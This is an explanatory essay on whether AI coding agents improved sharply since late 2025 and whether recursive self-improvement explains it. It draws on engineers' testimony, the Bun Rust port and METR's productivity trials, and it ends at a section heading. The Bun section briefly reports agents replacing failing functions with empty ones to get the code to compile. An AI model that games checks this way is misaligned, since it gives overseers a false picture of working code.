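# Perceived acceleration of AI in everyday engineering work, and whether recursive self-improvement is driving it

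## What acceleration and self-improvement mean

Since late 2025, many software engineers have reported that AI coding systems became far more capable within a few months. Over the same period, the companies that build these systems have said that AI now speeds up the development of new AI. Both reports could be true even if the gains engineers noticed did not come from AI improving itself, a process usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). To see why, one needs to know roughly how a model is made.

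### How developers make a model, and what they put around it

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next fragment. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set in two stages.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and code. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. After weeks or months of this on thousands of specialised chips, the model can continue almost any text, including computer programs, but it does not reliably follow instructions or complete tasks. Post-training teaches it to do both. Developers typically start with examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times,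 an automatic check or a second model scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

Programming suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can run the code and check whether the tests pass. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that training on a model's own output works where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. That alone is a reason to expect coding ability to improve faster than other abilities.

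A new model can beat its predecessor because the developer used more computing power ("compute"), more or better data, or better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures methods by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute, efficiency has tripled.

A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the product can still improve because the model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies instructions, tools, memory, checks and rules for when to stop. Chen and colleagues count a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone invokes it once. A coding agent that receives a bug report can open the relevant files, edit them, run the tests, read the error message and try again. If it couldn't run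 tests, the same model would have to get the fix right on the first attempt.

An engineer who notices that the agent has become better cannot tell from that experience whether the company changed the model's weights or only the software around them. To find out, someone has to change one while keeping the other the same. A tool improvement, in the narrow sense, is a gain that comes from a better harness, interface or working habit while the model stays the same.

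### Three claims that people run together

The most modest claim is that the coding tools got better. Evidence for it would come from giving the old and new tools the same tasks and seeing whether the new one finishes more of them, finishes longer ones, or needs fewer corrections. The source of the improvement doesn't matter for this claim.

A stronger claim is that AI-assisted AI research is faster, meaning that people develop new models sooner because AI does part of the work. Evidence for this would be a laboratory reaching a given research result in less time than it would have needed without AI, or algorithmic efficiency rising faster than growth in staff and compute can explain. The second is hard to show because staff and compute have grown so quickly. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect put headcount growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, at two-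 to threefold a year over 2022–2024, and growth in the total stock of AI chips at about 3.3-fold a year. Growth at those rates can produce fast progress without help from AI.

The strongest claim is that AI improves its successors in a self-sustaining loop, where each round of improvement leads to another at least as large without added outside effort. Suppose a new model lets a laboratory raise capability by 10% more than it otherwise would have. If the resulting model adds only 5%, and the one after that 2.5%, the gains shrink toward zero and total about 20%. This loop is recursive but not self-sustaining. If each round adds 10%, growth continues at a steady pace. If the rounds add 10%, 12%, and 14%, growth accelerates without added outside effort, and Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for this case. Supporting the claim would require several generations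 of models, each raising research productivity by at least as much as the one before, after subtracting the effect of new staff and new chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that current evaluations measure components of the loop but do not yet identify how better AI research ability causally affects the productivity of later development.

Better coding tools don't show that research is faster. The tools may have improved for ordinary reasons, such as more chips, more people and a training method that happens to suit code, and writing code is only part of making a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, separates engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Anthropic reported that its Claude models could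 match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals.

Faster research doesn't prove that the feedback is self-sustaining either. AI could give a laboratory one large speed-up that later models barely extend, because the easy discoveries come first and each later one takes more work. Nathan Lambert takes roughly this position in Interconnects AI's *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to reduce the gains, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

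### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The idea is much older than language models. I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. In June 2026 Anthropic defined it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and said it had not reached that point.

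Good's conclusion needs an extra premise. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, even fully automating research may not cause an explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if something that intelligence can't replace, such as compute for experiments, limits the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise places the threshold at the point where gains in research ability outweigh the growing difficulty of progress, not at any particular level of intelligence.

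Anthropic's definition is one of several, and a strict one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses RSI for "when AI systems help train their successors", which describes current practice. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise describes weak, non-autonomous loops as "arguably already at play", such as automated search for network designs and AI-assisted chip design. Lambert's definition is stricter than Willison's. It requires a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last and the process does not lose efficiency as it runs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's scheme, in which weak RSI optimises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while strong RSI improves the ability to improve. The paper concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form.

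People who define RSI differently may seem to disagree even when they agree on the facts. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that after Anthropic wrote that it was "not there yet", OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. Both statements can be correct, since early signs of a loop can appear while people still run it. Any claim about RSI raises the questions of how much of the development work people still do and whether the gains sustain themselves. "Full" RSI means that people do none of that work. The two questions are separate because progress could still slow in a fully automated laboratory, while gains could in principle sustain themselves in a laboratory full of people.

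### Level, speed and acceleration

"AI is accelerating" can mean that AI is very capable, that it is improving quickly, or that it is improving more quickly than it used to. Only the last is acceleration. The difference is easiest to see on a numerical scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The table shows three imaginary indices over three years.

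| Points gained each year | Total after year 1 | Total after year 2 | Total after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 30, 60, 120 | 30 | 90 | 210 |

An index that climbs 15 points every year sets a new record every year without accelerating. If the rate doubles once, to 30, and stays there, the index accelerates only at that step and gains 90 points in three years instead of 45. If the rate keeps doubling each year, the index gains 210 points, which is how explosive, self-sustaining feedback would look. The two doubling cases are identical after the first year, so one year of doubled progress is not enough to distinguish a lasting step up from the start of a runaway process.

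Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, deals with this by fitting alternative shapes to the data, including a straight line, a line with one bend, and curves that steepen throughout. It also tests whether models trained to reason at length before answering follow a separate trend. If they do, a bend in the overall line may reflect a new training method rather than AI speeding up AI research.

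Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the units. Another common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every seven months reaches 16 hours after 28 months. Plotted in hours, this growth curves sharply upward even though the doubling time is constant. Acceleration on this measure means a shorter doubling time. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 128 hours in the same 28 months. An index in points has a related weakness, because the step from 150 to 160 may not be as large in practical terms as the step from 120 to 130.

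### Why a faster coder does not make an equally faster company

Suppose that coding takes up 30% of the time in a project, a share chosen only for illustration, and that an AI agent makes the coding five times as fast. The coding shrinks from 30% of the original time to 6%, the other 70% stays as it was, and the project now takes 76% of the original time. It has become about 1.3 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the remaining 70% would limit the gain to about 1.4 times. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

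1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) applies the law to code generation and draws the same consequence: faster generation brings diminishing benefits while the other activities remain unchanged.

In practice, the other activities may take longer, because somebody has to review the extra code. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how AI speeds up individual work early in a process but adds work to the later stages, where an organisation produces its actual output, and some of the work comes back for correction. If review took 10% of the original project time and the extra code doubles that, the project takes 86% of the original time. It runs only about 1.16 times as fast, although the coder is still five times as fast. Anthropic reported that human code review became a new bottleneck as its volume of code grew.

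The law can also understate the benefit, since it assumes people keep doing the same mix of work. Anthropic's staff used Claude for exploratory tools and long-deferred repairs that nobody would otherwise have done. Such work has value, but less than its volume suggests, because somebody would probably have done it already if it were very valuable.

A person's uplift (how many times more work that person gets done with AI than without it) is therefore a poor guide to an organisation's acceleration, and the two can differ greatly. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that AI made them about 12 times as productive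 on average, while the company's own version of the ECI was rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

The two figures are less contradictory than they look. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much uplift it would take to double the pace of progress. Capability grows through both compute and better methods. If compute keeps its old pace, methods have to make up the whole difference by advancing two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two count equally, progress in methods grows only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra put the required uplift at roughly tenfold.

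That figure depends heavily on the equal weighting. At equal weights, speeding up methods 2.5 times requires about six times the labour. It requires four times the labour if labour counts for two thirds, and about 16 times if it counts for only one third. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. Its closeness to the 12 that staff reported is weak confirmation, because developers can overestimate their own uplift, as Anthropic acknowledges.

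## Engineers' reports of a jump in coding ability since late 2025

Engineers' own reports are the most direct evidence that coding tools improved. On 24 November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which many engineers ran inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The same month OpenAI released several versions of GPT-5.1 for its own agent, Codex, and GPT-5.2 followed within weeks. By January several well-known programmers had written that their work had changed, including some who had dismissed such tools a few months earlier.

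### Who reported a change, and about which tools

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, made the most visible reversal. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work". *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, from the news site The Decoder, reports his account that he did about 80% of his coding by hand in November and left about 80% of it to agents in December. In a February 2026 post that Willison quoted, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". His example, reported in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes. He thought it would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier.

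Simon Willison dates the change to November 2025. A year later, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), he wrote that Opus 4.5 was the first model he had used in Claude Code whose results were generally right by default. He had not used Claude Code daily before then, because he had to correct it so often that it didn't clearly speed him up.

Reports from former sceptics with no AI product to sell carry more weight. In *AI tribalism*, Lawson (2026) recalled that a year earlier he had thought language models were amusing toys, unfit for real software. By January, Claude Code was writing about 90% of his code. Willison collected several similar accounts. The programmer Max Woolf repeatedly tried to break Opus and Codex with tasks that would have taken him months, but they kept completing the tasks correctly. Chris Ashworth, who makes theatre software and distrusts generative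 AI, built a polished lighting application in a few days for an audience of three people. He said he hated having to call it a career-changing moment.

The largest numbers come from inside the AI laboratories. In a December 2025 post that Willison also quoted, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, reported 259 pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) over the previous thirty days. They added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, and he said Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written all of it. Because he removed almost as many lines as he added, we can't judge how much he achieved from the volume alone. A month later he put the AI-written share of code across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%". *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports a lower figure from an Anthropic spokesperson, 70% to 90%. In June 2026 Cherny told Fortune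 (2026) that he had not written a line by hand in about eight months. Taken literally, that would date the change to October 2025, before Opus 4.5 came out, but his number was approximate and Anthropic's staff can use models before release.

Some people built things outside their own trade. Dean Ball, a policy writer, reported in Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents* that in a month he had automated invoicing, built a system that gathers and analyses state AI bills, replicated three machine-learning papers, and made a model that predicts US corn yields, though he had yet to confirm its accuracy. Paul Ford, a writer who once ran a software firm, estimated that he would have charged $350,000 in 2021 for a data conversion he now did for a friend. That price included a product manager, a designer, two engineers and months of testing, so he was comparing a commercial product with a favour. The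 journalist Matthew Yglesias gave up building his own software after five months. In a since-deleted post that Willison preserved, he wrote that he would rather pay professional companies that use AI to make better software.

### Engineers who saw less, and a later round of jumps

Thorsten Ball, who works at Amp, which makes a coding agent, wrote in *Joy & Curiosity #66* (around December 2025) that some of his friends, "very experienced and very good programmers", called agents useless. They pointed to failed edits, badly named functions and tests the agent never ran. Ball couldn't reconcile their view with his own experience.

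Even the enthusiasts reported serious faults. Karpathy found that models build on wrong assumptions without checking them, and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In September 2026 Rick Brewster, the author of the image editor Paint.NET, said Claude had written 180,000 lines of code to replace a Windows graphics component. The rest of Paint.NET, which he has worked on for over 20 years, is about 700,000 lines. He said the work would never have happened without Claude, but that he could not possibly review all the new code, that he had to "babysit" Claude over memory handling, and that some of its design decisions were really bad.

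One commenter in a 2026 forum thread, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, wondered how much of the "inflection point" was marketing, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex still struggled to build him a game. Another commenter said that security researchers had also seen a big jump, but in the spring of 2026. Reports of progress on games came later. Kobsik reported in *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI* (2026) that in August Matt Shumer, who wrote the essay "Something Big Is Happening", posted a shooter in which Claude Opus 5 had generated everything on screen as code. In October, Willison declared a new turning point in *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (2026) because Opus 5.5 had built four games that he enjoyed playing. He wrote that earlier models could make something that looked like a game but wasn't fun.

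People report jumps at different times for different kinds of work, which fits poorly with the idea that one release changed everything in a single month.

### A case in detail: the Bun port

Most of this testimony is hard to check. Bun's port from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, is easier to check because the project develops its code in public. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a year, in Zig. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves after using it, and Bun had crashes and leaks where its code released memory twice, too early or never. Rust's compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) rejects many of those mistakes.

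In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports translating Bun's 535,496 lines of code into Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He estimated that this would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

He began with about three hours of conversation, which Claude turned into a guide for mapping Zig patterns onto Rust ones. A second document recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tested the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. About 50 workflows then did the work, most of them built as a loop in which one instance of Claude wrote or fixed a piece of code, two others with a separate context looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 instances ran at once.

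The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but nothing worked at first. The agents then had to clear the compiler errors, which numbered about 16,000 after one reorganisation of the code. Next, they reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. On 5 May, two days after starting, Sumner wrote that the code would very likely be thrown out, according to *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*. He merged it on 14 May, once every test passed on every platform. An outside tally of the commit history, *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, gives 6,755 commits, close to Sumner's own count of 6,778. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

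Sumner supervised the agents. Within minutes of the full run starting, they were overwriting each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced the failing functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped doing this within hours. He generally corrected the instructions rather than the code. That takes someone who can recognise what has gone wrong, and Sumner had been working on Bun since 2021.

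Two features made the job unusually suitable for agents. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide on requirements. Bun's tests were also written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the new version, and an agent could use them to check its work without asking anyone. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. A smaller project by Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, also had tests to rely on. His agent ran about 120 experiments on Liquid, the company's template software, and made it 53% faster on a benchmark. Willison thought this would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 existing tests.

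Tests catch only the problems they are written to check for. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working), all since fixed. In one, the port replaced a Zig check with a similar-looking Rust check that is removed from the finished product along with any code inside it, so a necessary function ran for developers but not for users. The 11 days also cover only the work up to the merge. In July, eight weeks after the merge and after 11 rounds of security review, the new version was still available to Bun's general users only as a preview, though Claude Code had been shipping with it since 17 June. Willison confirmed that Claude Code included the new version by finding 563 Rust file names inside his own copy.

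I take the port as strong evidence that agents can now do very large translations under expert supervision, but as much weaker evidence about designing something new or about code with few tests. The year of labour saved is Sumner's guess, and he says the realistic alternative was not doing the rewrite at all. Nobody ran the same workflows with an older model, so we can't tell how much of the result came from Fable. Sumner also credits the workflow feature in Claude Code, and says he would otherwise have had to write his own harness.

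The port slightly resembles self-improvement, since an Anthropic model rewrote software that Anthropic's own agent runs on. The measured benefit for Claude Code was a drop in typical startup time on Linux from 517 to 464 milliseconds. That improves the tool but does almost nothing to help build the next model.

### How steady progress can feel like a jump

In January 2026 Willison suggested that incremental improvements had tipped the models over "an invisible capability line". Small gains in per-step reliability could have this effect on long tasks. If a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is *p*ⁿ. Raising per-step reliability from 98% to 99.5% then increases success on a 50-step task from about 36% to 78%.

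| Reliability of each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |

Each row halves the error rate of the row above, so the assumed progress is steady. Someone with 10-step tasks sees a useful tool become slightly more useful. Someone with 50-step tasks sees a tool that usually fails become one that usually works, while for someone with 200-step tasks it still usually fails. This would explain why game builders and security researchers noticed their jumps months after web programmers did.

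The effect is larger because engineers choose whether to use an agent. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes 10 minutes, and a failed attempt takes another 30 minutes to untangle before the engineer does the job by hand anyway. Using the agent then takes about 67 minutes on average at a 36% success rate, which is longer than doing the job by hand, but only about 30 minutes at 78%. A sensible engineer would go from rarely using the agent to using it for most such jobs, much as Karpathy did between November and December.

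This calculation is crude, since real agents can notice a failed test and try again, and their mistakes are not independent of each other. Because mistakes can be repaired, a better harness can improve results without any change to the AI model. If the model still gets 2% of steps wrong but the harness catches and repairs three quarters of those errors, effective reliability per step rises to 99.5%, and the user sees the full improvement in task success from 36% to 78%.

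The arithmetic also doesn't show that progress was steady. Engineers would have felt a jump too if the models had suddenly started improving twice as fast. Telling the two cases apart requires repeated measurements on the same scale, such as time horizons, which people's memories can't provide.

### Other things that changed at the same time

The models and their harnesses changed together. Fowler credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness" in *November Inflection* (2026), and Willison also describes models paired with their harnesses in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026). The two are sometimes hard to separate even in principle. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue a task that outgrows the amount of text it can hold by pruning the history to what matters. The Claude Code harness already did something similar by automatically summarising earlier work.

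This also allowed longer runs. Cherny recalled that a year earlier Claude had worked for seconds or minutes at a time, while Ford described runs of an hour. An agent allowed to work for an hour can test and repair its output many times, so part of the apparent gain in ability may come from letting it run longer.

Engineers also changed how they worked. Fowler and Willison point out that the new models arrived just before the Christmas holidays, when busy people had time to experiment. That may be why Karpathy's change came in December, although the main release was in late November. Lawson learned to write a specification, refine it with Claude before coding began, and pass the result to a second AI tool that looks for bugs. By autumn 2026 Thorsten Ball, in *Joy & Curiosity #105*, was crediting three new practices at Amp with changing his work that year. One was demanding "irrefutable proof"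 from agents that their code works. Engineers elsewhere told him they were waiting for approvals, or had $50 a week to spend on a cheaper model. Two engineers could disagree about what agents can do simply because their employers set different limits on using them.

Cherny, Sumner and Thorsten Ball all work for companies that sell coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in reporting gains. They also have early access, large budgets and colleagues who build the tools, so their results may be real but not typical. Nolan notes that reported shares of AI-written code were much lower elsewhere, at about 30% for Microsoft (in April 2025, before the new models) and 29% of US-written Python functions on the code-hosting site GitHub in a study published in January 2026. Commercial interest can't explain Ashworth's or Lawson's reports, but selection might explain why we hear from them, since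 people who try a new model and notice no change rarely write about it.

### What the testimony can establish about the cause

I think the testimony is good evidence that the tools got better. Too many experienced people changed how they work within a few months, against their stated opinions and in some cases against their wishes, for hype alone to explain it. But the testimony is poor evidence of how much faster these people became, because developers often misjudge their own speed. Karpathy said the main effect was being able to do more things, including projects that had not been worth the effort before.

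These accounts offer little evidence about why the tools got better. The closest to a controlled comparison is Kobsik's report of a user who gave Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 the same prompt for a Roman siege engine and got more working parts from Opus 5. That suggests the model matters, but it is only one prompt, and people post such results because they are striking. Lawson, who had seen the change in his own work, wrote that he had no idea whether the cause was Opus 4.5, reinforcement learning or the clever design of Claude Code.

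Recursive self-improvement is even harder for users to observe. Cowen (2026) argued in *An AI Breakthrough that Will Go Down in History* that the releases of 5 February 2026 were historic because AI had done much of the programming behind them. He disclosed that he sits on an Anthropic advisory council. Even if he is right about the programming, Cherny's statement that Claude Code writes all of Claude Code is about the harness, and an AI-written harness can improve a product without speeding up development of the next model.

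## Measured effects on developers' speed and on finished software

People who switch to coding agents are poor judges of how much faster they have become, so researchers need to time them. The cleanest method is to randomly choose which of their planned tasks developers may use AI for, then compare the hours. METR has run two such experiments. Developers were slower with AI in the first and probably faster in the second, but so many were unwilling to work without AI in the second that METR doesn't trust its figures. Other researchers have measured output instead of hours, and found that a large increase in code leads to a much smaller increase in finished software.

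### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues for METR, 2025) timed 16 developers working on open-source projects between February and June 2025. The developers knew their code unusually well, having on average worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old, with more than a million lines of code and strict standards for accepting new work.

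Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens, submitted their work to the project's normal review, and reported their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

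Defining the tasks before the coin toss avoids a weakness in earlier field experiments, which counted lines of code, commits (saved bundles of changes) or pull requests. AI can raise all of these counts without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code. Earlier laboratory experiments found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server, a kind of program common in models' training data.

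Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists whom Becker and colleagues asked were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The 19% figure is adjusted for task difficulty. In the raw averages, the AI tasks took 34% longer, but judging by the developers' forecasts, they were also slightly harder. Because the confidence interval extends almost to zero, the trial is better evidence against a large speed-up than for a large slowdown. The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, they overestimated the benefit by 22 percentage points.

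Developers misjudged how AI would affect the time their jobs took, but they could tell which jobs would be long. Their forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, both with and without AI.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and, to a smaller extent, showing no visible activity. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

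The researchers considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, and so presumably used it where it did not help. They knew their code so well that AI could do little to speed them up, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better. The projects were big and complicated. The AI's output was unreliable, and most developers reported making major changes to it. Much of what contributors need to know about such projects is also not written down where a model could read it. Most of these conditions would be weaker in a small new project, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speed-ups there. They also warn that the trial was too small to determine how much any single factor mattered.

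Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had tried Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours. Rule-breaking doesn't explain the result either, because the researchers found only three cases in 54 recordings of tasks where AI was barred. AI may have led developers to do more work than they had planned, but the evidence is mixed. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, yet those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

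Some participants said working with AI took less effort. That could explain the gap between felt and measured speed, if people judge how long a job took partly by how tiring it was.

One participant's account fits this. He maintains a JavaScript project of about a million lines that imitates a web browser, and he did 19 tasks on weekends, nine of them with AI. A performance problem he expected to fix in 30 minutes took more than four hours. When he asked for many tests, the agent ignored the conventions in neighbouring files, so he kept checking the output and rewriting his prompt. One model would not implement a web standard without adding a constant that the standard doesn't contain. He found repetitive tasks more engaging with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but looking back, he did not think they went faster. He expected more from running several agents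 at once, which the trial was not designed to measure.

### The second experiment and the people who stayed out

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 worked on more varied projects, some of them small or new. METR published the results in February 2026 with a warning not to rely on them (METR, 2026).

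| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI, although METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both later estimates are speed-ups, and both intervals include zero. Among the returning developers, the estimate moved by 37 percentage points within a year, but the later estimate is based on ten people and its interval slightly overlaps the first trial's. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) pooled all the tasks from the second experiment and found a speed-up of 6%.

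METR distrusts these numbers mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from them. More developers than before said they would not do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

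An invented example shows how much this can hide. Anna and Ben each have ten tasks that take two hours apiece by hand. AI cuts four of Anna's tasks to 30 minutes and doesn't help with the other six. It cuts all ten of Ben's to 30 minutes. Ben declines to take part. Anna joins, but submits only one of the four tasks on which AI helps her.

| Tasks counted | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Change in time |
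|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, Anna's and Ben's | 40 | 19 | −53% |
| Anna's ten | 20 | 14 | −30% |
| The seven that Anna submits | 14 | 12.5 | −11% |

AI halves the time these two people need, but the experiment reports a reduction of only 11%. The coin tosses are fair for the seven tasks that Anna submits, but the result leaves out the 13 she doesn't submit. Adding more participants like Anna would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

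Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers tend to abandon the longest tasks, the measured average time without AI is too short. Agents also made working time harder to measure, since a developer may work on something else while an agent runs. It isn't obvious whether an hour of agent time with ten minutes of attention should count as an hour or as ten minutes.

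METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. It thinks the true effect is probably larger than its estimates, though only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out, which limits the bias. Lower pay may also have kept some people away, regardless of their views on AI.

TFD made a rough estimate of the effect of the tasks and developers missing from its data. AI cut completion time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on other tasks. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. TFD estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the best cases in the data. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, but the true speed-up could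 still be higher, because at least one developer held back the kind of task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without, a far larger saving than any in the sample.

### Faster tasks and more valuable work

Even a perfect timing experiment would not show how much more useful work people get done, because AI changes which tasks they choose. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of what they produce. If people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two speed-ups.

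In one of METR's examples, an engineer writes documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours each. AI cuts a pull request to one hour and does nothing for documents. The engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between the two, so output goes from four documents and 0.8 pull requests to four of each. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, a speed-up of 67%. The new day's work would once have taken 24 hours, a speed-up of 200%. To measure value, METR assumes that documents and pull requests are useful only in combination, and takes the square root of the two counts multiplied together. Value then rises from about 1.8 to 4, or by 124%.

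An engineer who thinks "this would have taken me three days" is estimating the 200% figure, so the estimate can be accurate and still overstate the gain. METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", which a person takes on only because AI has made it easy. Paul Ford's data conversion for a friend looks like an example. Estimates of time savings based on records of agent sessions have the same problem. METR (2026) published an exploratory analysis of this kind in February, and its author called the resulting factor "a soft upper bound" on the true gain.

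METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026 about how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the increase in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

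The survey suggests that people feel a growing benefit, but there are reasons to doubt the size of the gains they reported. March 2025 falls within METR's first trial, when experienced developers also reported a gain but were actually slower. The survey covers a different and broader group, so 1.3 times could still be right for many of them. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

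### A company that tried to double its output

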